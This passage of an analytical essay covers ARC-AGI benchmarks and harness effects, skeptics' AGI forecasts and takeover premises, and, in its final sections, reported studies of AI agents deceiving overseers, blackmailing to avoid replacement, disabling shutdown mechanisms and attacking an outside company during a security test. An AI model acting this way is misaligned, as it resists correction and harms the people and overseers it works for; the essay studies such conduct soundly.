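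The new tasks combine several rules. In one, the solver has to notice that coloured rectangles with holes serve as a key, so that a shape with two holes takes the colour of the rectangle with two holes. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the solver has to work out all the earlier positions to find the last. Combining rules defeats brute-force programs such as icecuber's, which won the 2020 contest and scored 17% on the first version of ARC but 1.6% on the second.

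ARC Prize paid 407 people to try candidate tasks and kept only those that at least two people solved. People succeeded in 75% of their attempts at the remaining tasks and took 2.7 minutes on average, compared with about 30 seconds for a task in the first version. Chollet still described the test as easy for people, but this was a looser description than before, since they failed a quarter of their attempts.

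In May 2025 ARC Prize reported that o3 had scored 3.0%, and it treated any score under 5% as noise. That year's contest limited computing power, and the winning team, from NVIDIA, scored 24%. By February 2026 the best commercial system had passed 80%. In July Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

The organisers doubted that such scores still measured adaptation to new problems. Their paper on the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes how a developer could score well without seeing a hidden task. A model invents puzzles in the same style, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training puzzles cover almost everything the hidden tasks could contain.

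Their evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive ARC grids as digits, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention ARC or the colours, yet Gemini correctly wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. This shows that Gemini had been trained on a good deal of ARC material, but not that Google generated puzzles to beat the test, because Chollet had published hundreds of tasks that anyone could use.

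A test by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute is better evidence. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public tasks from both versions, with the digits replaced by symbols such as "!" and "?". The puzzles were otherwise identical, but GPT-5.2 did substantially worse on both sets, so some of its ability depended on the familiar digits. The researchers called the study preliminary and tested only one model.

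### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 environments, which are small games with several levels. On each turn the model receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and chooses one action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan.

The environment tu93, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, played it in a setup that let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then a second for the combat rules and a third to model the patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with what it saw.

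The score depends on how many actions the model needs. If a person needs *h* actions to complete a level and the model needs *a*, the model's score for that level is:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

*h* is roughly the median for people who completed the level the first time they saw it. A model that beats it can earn only a small bonus. Later levels count for more. In a five-level environment, the first level has weight 1 and the last has weight 5.

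Suppose a model matches the human figure on level 1, needs twice as many actions on level 2 and four times as many on level 3, and never completes levels 4 and 5. Its score for the environment is:

$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.0625}{15} \approx 11\%$$

Without the penalty for extra actions it would have scored 40%. Squaring the ratio punishes models that try things at random until something works.

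This score is closer to Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence than the percentages on earlier versions were. His formula divided skill by experience and prior knowledge. Each action in a game is a unit of experience, but the score does not account for prior knowledge. The formula also ignored computing power, and ARC-AGI-3 likewise does not limit how long a model can think between moves.

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the environments. It tested each one on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two completed every level. The 100% figure therefore does not mean that an ordinary person can solve all of them.

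### The scores and the two harnesses

ARC Prize ran the tests behind all the scores in this table.

| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3, medium setting | 3.0% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Best system | Above 80% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
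| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |

The 0.50% figure comes from a revision of the scoring in April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that at launch ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of the ten people, and that the top score was 0.37%. Switching to the median made the test slightly easier for machines.

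A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. A language model retains nothing between requests, so it can use its earlier work only if the harness sends that work back. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself and lost the rest of its reasoning after each move. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long conversation so the model can keep using it.

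OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, against 7.8% in ARC Prize's. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that he rejected harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer could use, as long as the company reported them and the cost. This was a concession, because in March ARC Prize had planned to publish official scores without any special harness.

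Lost memory seems to explain most of the gap between Astra's two scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", well above its best result with the Standard harness. TNW also corrected its own earlier coverage, which had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The two scores came from different harnesses, so the comparison greatly exaggerates the progress between the models.

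A fair comparison between models uses the same harness for each. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%. With OpenAI's features, Astra scored 99.9% and Sol scored 38.3%, though OpenAI measured Sol's score itself. Astra was far ahead in both cases, although Sol was only about two months older. The Provider Adapter score is more appropriate for a comparison with people, because a person playing the games remembers earlier moves and the reasons for them. On that harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

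The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 environments, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game before bonuses.

Familiarity may explain part of the progress here too. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder reports that on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with two other leading models, and its gain over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. When a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thought these results were consistent with training on similar games, although his test could not show what Anthropic had trained on.

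Later publications have not changed this assessment much. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) reported the same two scores and said they leave open whether Astra meets OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper from November, argues that success on ARC-AGI-3 depends on perception, not planning. If so, the games measure something other than reasoning, which their designers had meant to be the hard part.

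### ConceptARC and the intended rule

Mitchell's group was less interested in harder puzzles than in whether a model that gives the right answer has understood the puzzle. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced several puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and reported that people did much better than the programs of the time. Later that year, the group's *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) concluded that a large gap remained between people and GPT-4.

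By 2025 the gap in scores between models and people had closed. Beger and colleagues gave 480 ConceptARC tasks to o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked each model for its rule as well as its answer. Given the grids as text and a tool for running Python code, o3 got 75.6% right, compared with 73% for people.

The team then read the rules and sorted them by whether they matched the idea the designers intended, fit the examples in some other way, or were wrong. In one task the input is a row of colours and the answer is the middle one. A person gave that as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This fits the examples and happens to produce the right answer, but it relies on the arbitrary digits that stand for the colours.

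| | Correct answers | Share of correct answers that rested on an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | About 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | About 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | About 19% |
| People | 73% | About 7% |

The difference between o3 and people is real but smaller than the last column suggests. The team could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers because they were missing or unclear. If those rules divided like the rest, people used the intended rule on about 67% of all tasks and o3 on at most 55%. People also worked from pictures and the models from digits, and nobody has tested whether people given only the digits would take the same shortcuts.

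A model's stated rule might also differ from the method it used. Beger and colleagues checked this and found that the answer followed from the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases they examined, whether or not the answer was right. However, when they ran a sample of tasks three times, a model's stated rule fell into the same category every time for only a little over half of the tasks.

When the models received pictures, their scores fell sharply, but the rules they stated were often better than their answers. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right and stated the intended rule for 40%. The study therefore suggests that a score alone, whether high or low, does not prove whether a model has grasped the abstract idea.

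*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 1,600 new tasks on the same 16 concepts. Two of the team had worked on the 2025 study, but Mitchell was not involved. The team examined the internal states of the models they tested and found that tasks with the same kind of operation, such as removing or recolouring objects, formed clusters even when the details differed a good deal. This suggests that the models form some of the abstractions Mitchell doubted they had, though clusters alone do not show that a model uses those abstractions to reach its answers.

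### Whether Chollet moved the finish line

The complaint is that skeptics propose a test that machines fail, present the failure as proof that something is missing, and propose another test when machines pass. ARC went through this twice in two years, and ARC Prize described the gap it measures as "definitionally a moving target". If skeptics count every failure against machines but never accept a pass as settling the question, the tests cannot prove the skeptics wrong.

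Chollet replies that each version targets an ability that current systems lack. The first version tested whether a system could adapt to a new problem at all, the second whether it could combine several rules, and the third whether it could explore and find its own goals. He also argues that the sequence has an end. After the o3 result, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create a test that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

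The first part of the complaint fits ARC-AGI-3 better than ARC-AGI-2. In December 2024 Chollet credited o3 with the ability to combine what it knew to solve a new problem, and ARC-AGI-2 mostly required more of the same ability. Work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, when no machine was close to passing the first version, so he didn't create it to escape an embarrassing result. ARC-AGI-3 did test something new. It also tested ARC Prize's prediction that machines would need many more actions than people even when they won. After Astra's result, ARC Prize reported that the prediction was wrong for the leading models.

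Chollet's 2019 argument supports replacing the tests. If developers can reach any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, as he argued, every published test eventually stops being a good measure of intelligence, and he should have expected the signs that models were familiar with ARC's digits. ARC-AGI-3's focus on exploration is not a new idea of intelligence either, since his coffee-making robot would also need to explore an unfamiliar kitchen.

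The 2019 paper gives Chollet less support on what a pass means. In it he speculated that a program that matched people on ARC could learn a wide range of other tasks, but he did not conclude that o3 had this ability when it reached the average person's score. He stated the rule about running out of tests only in 2024, shortly before it became useful to him. His explanation that developers buy skill could also be used to dismiss any pass, unless someone independently checks whether it applies, as Beger and colleagues did by changing the symbols.

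The rule about running out of tests could at least prove him wrong, and the results are moving in that direction. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before a machine matched the average person. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about eleven months before a score above 80%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six before Astra's 99.9%. In July the blogger Alberto extrapolated the trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and predicted that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year. His prediction was correct for the Provider Adapter harness but premature for the Standard one.

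ARC Prize argues that its games are still much simpler than the real world because their rules never change and each has a fixed goal. That leaves room for a fourth test that ordinary people would find easy. But the two subjects it named for future benchmarks were open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. Very few people can design an AI system, so a machine that failed a test of recursive self-improvement would not be failing at something ordinary people find easy. Chollet could use that failure to argue that superintelligence is still some way off, but under his own rule it would not count as evidence that AGI is also some way off.

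## 2024 to 2026: nearer dates for human-level AI and continued doubt about takeover

ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI because it defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It also expects an AGI to solve its latest games on the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. François Chollet, who reviewed the Astra announcement before it appeared, now expects a machine to meet ARC Prize's definition years earlier than he once did. Yann LeCun, who said in 2022 that nobody could put a date on human-level AI, has since given a rough one, but neither man has come to fear a takeover.

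### Chollet moves his date once

In 2025 Chollet told Dwarkesh Patel that his estimate for AGI had fallen from about ten years to about five. He had shortened it because reasoning models had begun to adapt to new problems, as he had conceded after o3.

He gave a similar date, 2030 or the early 2030s, in Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast episode from the start-up investor Y Combinator recorded around the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March. His 2025 estimate of five years also implied 2030, so the forecast hardly moved between the two interviews, although the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to above 80% in that time. This fits his view that developers can get high scores through practice on similar puzzles. The forecast predates Astra, however, which ARC Prize described as a "step-function change" in what the leading models can do.

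Chollet does not expect language models to be the best route to AGI. He left Google in late 2024 and founded Ndea with Mike Knoop, his partner in the ARC Prize. Ndea aims to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs. To predict where a thrown ball will land, a neural network adjusts thousands of parameters until its predictions fit the example throws. A program search looks for a short formula that fits them, and a correct formula also works for throws unlike the examples. The Lightcone episode also discusses whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code.

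The episode also covers why coding agents had suddenly started to work so well, and the limits of language models in fields where answers are hard to verify. Software can run a model's code and check immediately whether it passes the tests, so the model can practise on an enormous number of tasks without a human marker. No such test exists for a business strategy or a historical essay. If Chollet is right, agents will keep improving fastest at programming and mathematics, and their results there will make them look more general than they are.

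It is harder to say what his date depends on. If AGI by 2030 requires Ndea's method or something like it to succeed, his forecast is a guess about when something will be invented, and people have a poor record with such guesses. If he thinks the large laboratories will reach AGI anyway by a less efficient route, he has moved a long way towards the people he argued with in 2024.

In September 2026 Chollet returned to another of his forecasts, a 2021 prediction that almost every branch of science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Many people objected at the time, but he now thought the idea was "looking obvious by the day", according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*. Elon Musk replied that the timeline was conservative and that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or 2028.

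Musk was making a much larger claim. Chollet had compared science to companies such as Walmart, which came to depend on software but still sells groceries. A biologist could likewise do most of her work with AI and still need a laboratory. Musk's record is also a reason to discount his date. In 2024 he expected AI to be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest.

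On takeover, Chollet has compared intelligence to a route-finding program, which works out how to reach a destination but does not choose it. In 2019 he worried about companies and governments using AI to control people. A nearer date for human-level AI makes that worry more urgent, but it gives him no new reason to expect machines to seek control for themselves.

### LeCun leaves Meta

In March 2024 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. By October he was saying that the planning machine with a world model that he had proposed in 2022 might take years to get working, "if not a decade". He became more definite for a different reason from Chollet's. Progress in language models did not impress him, but he had come to think that he knew which concepts were missing, so his date is an estimate of how long his own research programme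 will take.

LeCun still dislikes the term AGI. In December 2025 he dismissed the idea of general intelligence, arguing that human intelligence is specialised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis argued that no finite system can be good at everything, but that the human brain is still extremely general. Eliezer Yudkowsky had given Chollet much the same answer in 2017. The dispute makes little difference to LeCun's forecast, since he also expects machines to eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent.

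In November 2025 LeCun announced that he would leave Meta after twelve years to start a company. Earlier that year Meta had set up a laboratory under the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang to pursue superintelligence with language models, which LeCun considered a dead end. His company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, is trying to build world models and raised about $1 billion in March 2026. LeCun now has a financial interest in language models falling short, as Chollet does through Ndea, but that is no reason to dismiss their arguments, which both men had made for years before they had investors.

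LeCun restated the argument at Davos in January 2026. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026) collects his remarks there alongside those of several heads of AI companies. LeCun said that the methods behind language models "do not work for high-dimensional continuous noisy data", and that they had succeeded with language because language is easy.

This was the reasoning behind his 2022 design. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next fragment of text, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. When a camera turns to show the rest of a room, a system can reasonably predict that there is a door somewhere, but not the texture of somebody's dress.

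LeCun added that planning at several levels at once, one aim of his 2022 proposal, was still a completely unsolved problem. He thought AI companies neglected such problems because they were all "digging the same trench" and feared falling behind if they tried anything different.

Eight months later, Astra succeeded on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reported that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact models of how they worked and invented its own shorthand for them. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. Others listed which levers to lengthen or shorten, and in what order. LeCun describes using a world model as predicting the effects of actions and choosing a plan accordingly, so the result counts against any broad claim that language models cannot do it. The games are neither continuous nor noisy, so the result does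 not count against his narrower claim about video and robots.

How much the narrower claim matters depends on the definition of AGI. LeCun's evidence in January was that nobody had built a useful domestic robot or a car that could drive itself anywhere. That is strong evidence against an early date if AGI has to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher, but much weaker evidence if it only has to do what a person can do at a computer, which includes a great deal of scientific and office work.

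LeCun continued to dismiss the risk of AI takeover. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S.", and he thought the systems of the time were less intelligent than a cat. That comparison can only reassure people about existing systems, and since he expects much better ones within about a decade, his case has to rest on the safeguards he plans to build into them.

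### Marcus and Ng ask what would count

On 6 September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to Astra. Within hours Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but it also accused Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then arguing from another.

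In October 2025, Marcus, Yoshua Bengio and many others proposed that AGI should match the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. They divided this into ten broad abilities, such as memory and reasoning, and gave GPT-5 a total score of 57%. Marcus had set another standard in a December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's book warmly in 2015. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Some are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or writing a legal brief without invented cases. Three others are writing Pulitzer-quality books, writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making Nobel-quality discoveries.

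Forrester is right that those three tasks describe something closer to superintelligence than to AGI, since almost nobody could do even one of them. Brundage can't win with the other seven alone, so he needs at least one achievement at the level of a major prize. But Marcus fixed the list about twenty months before Astra appeared, so he did not invent it to escape an awkward result. He was wrong to treat the terms of a wager as a definition. The 2025 definition is a better test of Huang's claim, and Huang could have used it.

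Marcus declined to sign the extinction statement in 2023, but in July 2025 he wrote that his estimate of the chance that AI would wipe out humanity had risen from about 1% to a few percent. He raised it because he had become more worried about Musk, whose chatbot Grok had just praised Hitler in public, and about how much harm a very rich man with little patience for safety could do with a powerful system. He still doubted that AGI was near, so his views had shifted in the opposite way from Chollet's.

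Andrew Ng also complained about definitions. In 2024 he said that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can was still many decades away. In January 2026 he wrote that AGI had become a term of hype and proposed a new test for it. A judge gives a person or machine several days of useful work on a computer with internet access, perhaps after the kind of training a call-centre employee gets. A machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled person. Because the judge can choose any work, a company cannot train for the test in advance, as Chollet complained companies could with fixed benchmarks. The test would also make it possible to check Ng's own forecast, which implies that no machine will pass until the middle of the century or later. He doubted that AI would cause extinction for a different reason, which was that he could not see how it would happen.

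### Mitchell, Kelly and Pinker on the concept

Nearer dates for human-level AI mean little to Melanie Mitchell because she thinks general intelligence is badly defined. In a March 2024 essay in *Science*, she wrote that many AI researchers think of it as the ability to optimise for any goal, while cognitive scientists study abilities that people acquired for life in a particular body and society. She expected long-term scientific study, rather than media debates, to settle what AGI is and could do. Her group's work on ConceptARC gives her a reason to distrust rising scores, since some models reached right answers by rules that nobody intended, but it is no reason to think that the models of 2030 will do the same.

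In 2017, Kevin Kelly thought there would be many kinds of artificial mind and no single machine better than people at everything. He has since compared intelligence to a chemical compound, made of many elements of cognition that nobody has yet fully listed. On this view, machines can overtake people in one element after another for decades, and the word AGI marks no particular moment. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expressed a related view in the remarks that Kinas collected. He said he had never liked the terms AGI or superintelligence, because they suggest a single point at which everything changes. But he also thought models might be doing most or all of a software engineer's work within six to twelve months. Kelly's objection to the concept is therefore compatible with very fast progress.

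Steven Pinker had no date to revise, because he considered the concept of AGI incoherent. His confidence that AI would not take over rested on two other claims, that intelligence brings no wish for power and that engineers test what they build. A nearer date for AGI affects only the second claim, because it leaves less time for testing.

### Dates in the wider field

The skeptics moved their dates for human-level AI closer, as other researchers did. AI Impacts, which listed the answers to Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey, has run larger surveys asking researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2022 the combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2060. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then came out, and in late 2023, when 2,778 researchers replied, the date was 2047.

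Hassabis shortened his timeline faster. In December 2025 he said that AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying 2028 or 2029, and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. His definition is stricter than most. In January he had said that AGI must have every cognitive ability people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. He also admitted choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so part of the change may be in tone.

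Even Hassabis put the odds that existing methods are enough for AGI at only 50-50 in January, and thought one or two more breakthroughs might be needed, certainly fewer than five. The 76% of experts in *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* who doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI could therefore still expect it soon, if they think someone will quickly find the missing parts. Chollet and LeCun are in this position, and both have started companies to find those parts.

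The median researcher in the AI Impacts surveys put the chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% in both 2022 and 2023, although the date for human-level machines had come 13 years closer. The two surveys questioned different samples, and 5% is the sort of round number people choose when they are guessing. Still, the nearer date did not make the typical researcher noticeably more afraid. Bengio was unusual in changing his mind about both the date and the danger in 2023.

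### What a takeover needs besides ability

A takeover requires more than a very capable machine. The table lists five other premises and the skeptics who deny them.

| Further premise | Who denies it | Does less time make it more likely? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine has a reason to seek control | LeCun, Pinker and Mitchell | No |
| Its developers fail to prevent or notice this | LeCun and Pinker, who rely on safeguards and testing | Yes, there is less time to test |
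| People give it enough access to act | Nobody on the list clearly does, and Marcus fears it | Perhaps, if companies hurry |
| Nobody else can stop it | LeCun, who expects defenders to have better AI, and Chollet, who expects no sudden lead | Yes, if defences take years to build |
| People cannot recover afterwards | Brooks, who expects milder machines to give warning | Yes, the warnings come closer together |

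Denying any one of these is enough to deny the takeover, so a skeptic can move a date without contradiction. The probability of a takeover by some year *T* is:

$$P(\text{takeover by } T) = P(\text{AGI by } T) \times q$$

Here *q* is the probability that the other premises all hold, given AGI. Suppose a skeptic puts *q* at 2% and used to think AGI had a 20% chance of arriving by 2035. His estimate of the chance of a takeover by then was 0.4%. If he raises the 20% to 60% and keeps *q* the same, that estimate rises to 1.2%. He can truthfully say that his view of takeover has not changed, because he means *q*, but he should now be three times as concerned about a takeover by 2035.

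The harder question is whether *q* should stay the same. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, introduced a September 2025 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo by saying that nobody knows how to specify the values of such machines, and that people might have only a few more years to learn how. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thought that AGI could arrive by 2029 and that a race between the United States and China could end in a takeover by AI systems with the wrong goals. On this view a nearer date also raises *q*, because there is less time to correct errors.

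An invented calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose that researchers are equally likely to solve the problem of controlling such machines in any year, and that on average it takes them 20 years. The probability that the problem is still unsolved after *t* years is:

$$e^{-t/20}$$

The probability that AGI arrives before a solution does is about 22% if AGI is 30 years away and about 78% if it is five years away, which is three and a half times as high. The calculation is irrelevant to skeptics who think there is no problem to solve because machines will have no reason to seek control, but it applies fully to anybody who relies on testing and safeguards, as LeCun and Pinker do in part.

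LeCun can answer with an argument he used against Stuart Russell in 2019, that nobody can make a machine safe before knowing how it will work. If he is right, the years before machines come close to human level do little to make AI safe. The date of AGI would then matter less than how long machines stay at the level of a mouse or a small child, while people can still study and correct them.

This argument has some merit, because researchers can now run experiments on working language models that nobody could have run in 2015. But LeCun and Chollet both expect human-level AI to come from a different design. By LeCun's reasoning, much of what researchers learn about the safety of language models will then not carry over, and the useful time for testing will start when his or Chollet's design begins to work. LeCun thought in 2024 that this might take years, and if human-level AI arrives within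 about a decade, only a few years are left for testing. Chollet's design has one safety advantage, because engineers can read a short symbolic program but not a large neural network. Pinker had asked for systems of this kind in 2023, but Ndea has yet to show that such programs can do what neural networks do.

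## 2024 to 2026: language-model agents and the question of machine motives

An earlier arrival of human-level AI would bring a takeover closer only if capable machines had some reason to seek control. Yann LeCun, Steven Pinker and Melanie Mitchell all denied that machines would seek it, and in 2019 nobody had a machine to test this on. By 2024 researchers could test it on language-model agents by counting how often an agent sends a threatening email, changes a file or ignores an order to stop.

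There are three possible explanations for such behaviour. The agent may have a drive to dominate, which Pinker and LeCun thought only evolution or a designer could supply. It may be taking steps that help with almost any goal, such as gaining access or avoiding shutdown, as instrumental convergence implies. Or it may be pursuing its assigned task with too little regard for limits. Clear instructions help distinguish these explanations. An agent that values its own survival should resist shutdown even when its instructions put shutdown first, while an agent that only wants to finish its task should stop resisting. Nobody can observe a motive directly, so "want" here means what a model writes in its reasoning and then does.

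### Models that faced replacement

Apollo Research, a London group that tests AI systems for deception, reported in December 2024 that five of six leading models deceived their overseers or worked against them in some staged scenarios. In many of the prompts, the testers stressed that the model must achieve its goal, so their instructions were partly responsible for the behavior.

In May 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to the email of a fictional company. The messages showed that another AI system would soon replace Opus and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Opus threatened to reveal the affair in most runs. The testers had also prompted it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions, which strongly hinted that it should respond to the news of its replacement.

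Anthropic published a larger study a month later, with 16 models from several developers. Each model played an AI called Alex that controlled a company's email, and an executive with a secret affair planned to shut Alex down that day. Futurism gives the number of samples as 100, and Willison describes Anthropic's chart of the rates for five models:

| Model | Runs that ended in blackmail |
|---|---|
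| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

With 100 runs, chance can move a rate of 80% by about eight points either way, so the differences among the last three models could be due to chance. According to VentureBeat, the leading models' blackmail rates ranged from 65% to 96% when they faced both a threat of shutdown and a conflict between their goals and the company's. Some models also resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement without any conflict over goals. That looks more like self-preservation, although an AI also cannot do its job once it has been replaced.

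Anthropic itself raised the main objection, that its researchers had limited the options and "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). At a real company, an AI could raise its concerns with somebody else, so the 96% blackmail rate does not estimate how often Claude would blackmail an employer. But a docile machine would have accepted failure, and the models usually did not.

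Another objection is that the models were imitating fiction. They learned from text that includes many stories about computers that refuse to be switched off, and an affair discovered hours before a shutdown resembles a fictional plot. The models may simply have continued the story. This could well explain part of the result, and it would mean that the blackmail reveals little about any lasting goal. However, it also exposes a gap in the no-drive-to-dominate argument. Language models did not evolve instincts, but they learned to write from people who have them, and an executive who receives the threat is little better off if the model was only imitating a character.

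The evidence on leading prompts is mixed. According to Fortune (2026), a Google DeepMind team found that scheming and sabotage almost disappeared when it removed language stressing the importance of the goal from its prompts, and that businesses almost never use such language. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz then tested, without such language, whether a model would protect another AI model from being switched off. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a history of good relations with the other model.

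Protecting a colleague does not help the model with its own task, so neither simple pursuit of that task nor instrumental convergence easily explains this result. Imitation explains it better, since loyalty between colleagues is common in human writing and the researchers had supplied the friendly history. The result counts against LeCun's 2019 assumption that one AI could reliably police another, though it is not evidence of a wish to dominate.

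### Models told to allow their own shutdown

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, used a simpler test. A model solves basic maths problems one at a time. After the third, a warning appears that the computer will shut down if the model asks for another, and the instructions tell the model to allow the shutdown. In the first results, from May 2025, OpenAI's codex-mini interfered with the shutdown in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1, Benzinga reported. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models complied every time.

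*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a later version with thirteen models. When the prompt only warned of the shutdown, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt also told them to comply, o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in none, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that it must comply even if its task was unfinished, and to 2% when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

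Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that Grok 4's rate of shutdown resistance rose from 93% to 97% under strict wording, rather than falling. Palisade tried several versions of the prompt, with the instruction in different places, which may account for the difference. Its researchers considered a survival tendency and unclear instructions as explanations, but thought they could not fully account for the resistance.

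The best evidence on motive comes from a follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* It examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in Palisade's test and found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to finish the maths problems, which it took to be its main goal. The resistance vanished when the researchers stated that compliance with shutdown came first. Thorstad adds that three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent that cared about its own survival should have resisted harder on learning this.

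That is strong evidence for task-pursuit, but it is less reassuring than it seems, because the original instruction was not very ambiguous. A guest told to hand over the car keys when asked would understand that this applies even if he has errands left to run. The clearer wording also worked because someone had already noticed the conflict between the task and the shutdown and written a rule for it. The worked example of 2019 had no rule against sending the owner on errands.

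Thorstad thinks the shutdown tests provide little evidence about catastrophe. No model could do significant harm in them, they come from one study of one task, and once the models were instructed to comply, most of the resistance came from one of the thirteen, Grok. His earlier point about agents with several goals applies here too. An agent that places some value on human welfare could resist an interruption to a maths quiz and still accept shutdown when its actions threatened everyone. This is a good reason not to infer a risk of extinction directly from behaviour on a quiz. Treating the problem as Grok's alone is less persuasive, because the three most capable models all usually resisted when nobody had told them not to.

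### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a practice program and specifies one weakness in it, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to complete this way, which ExploitGym's designers did not intend.

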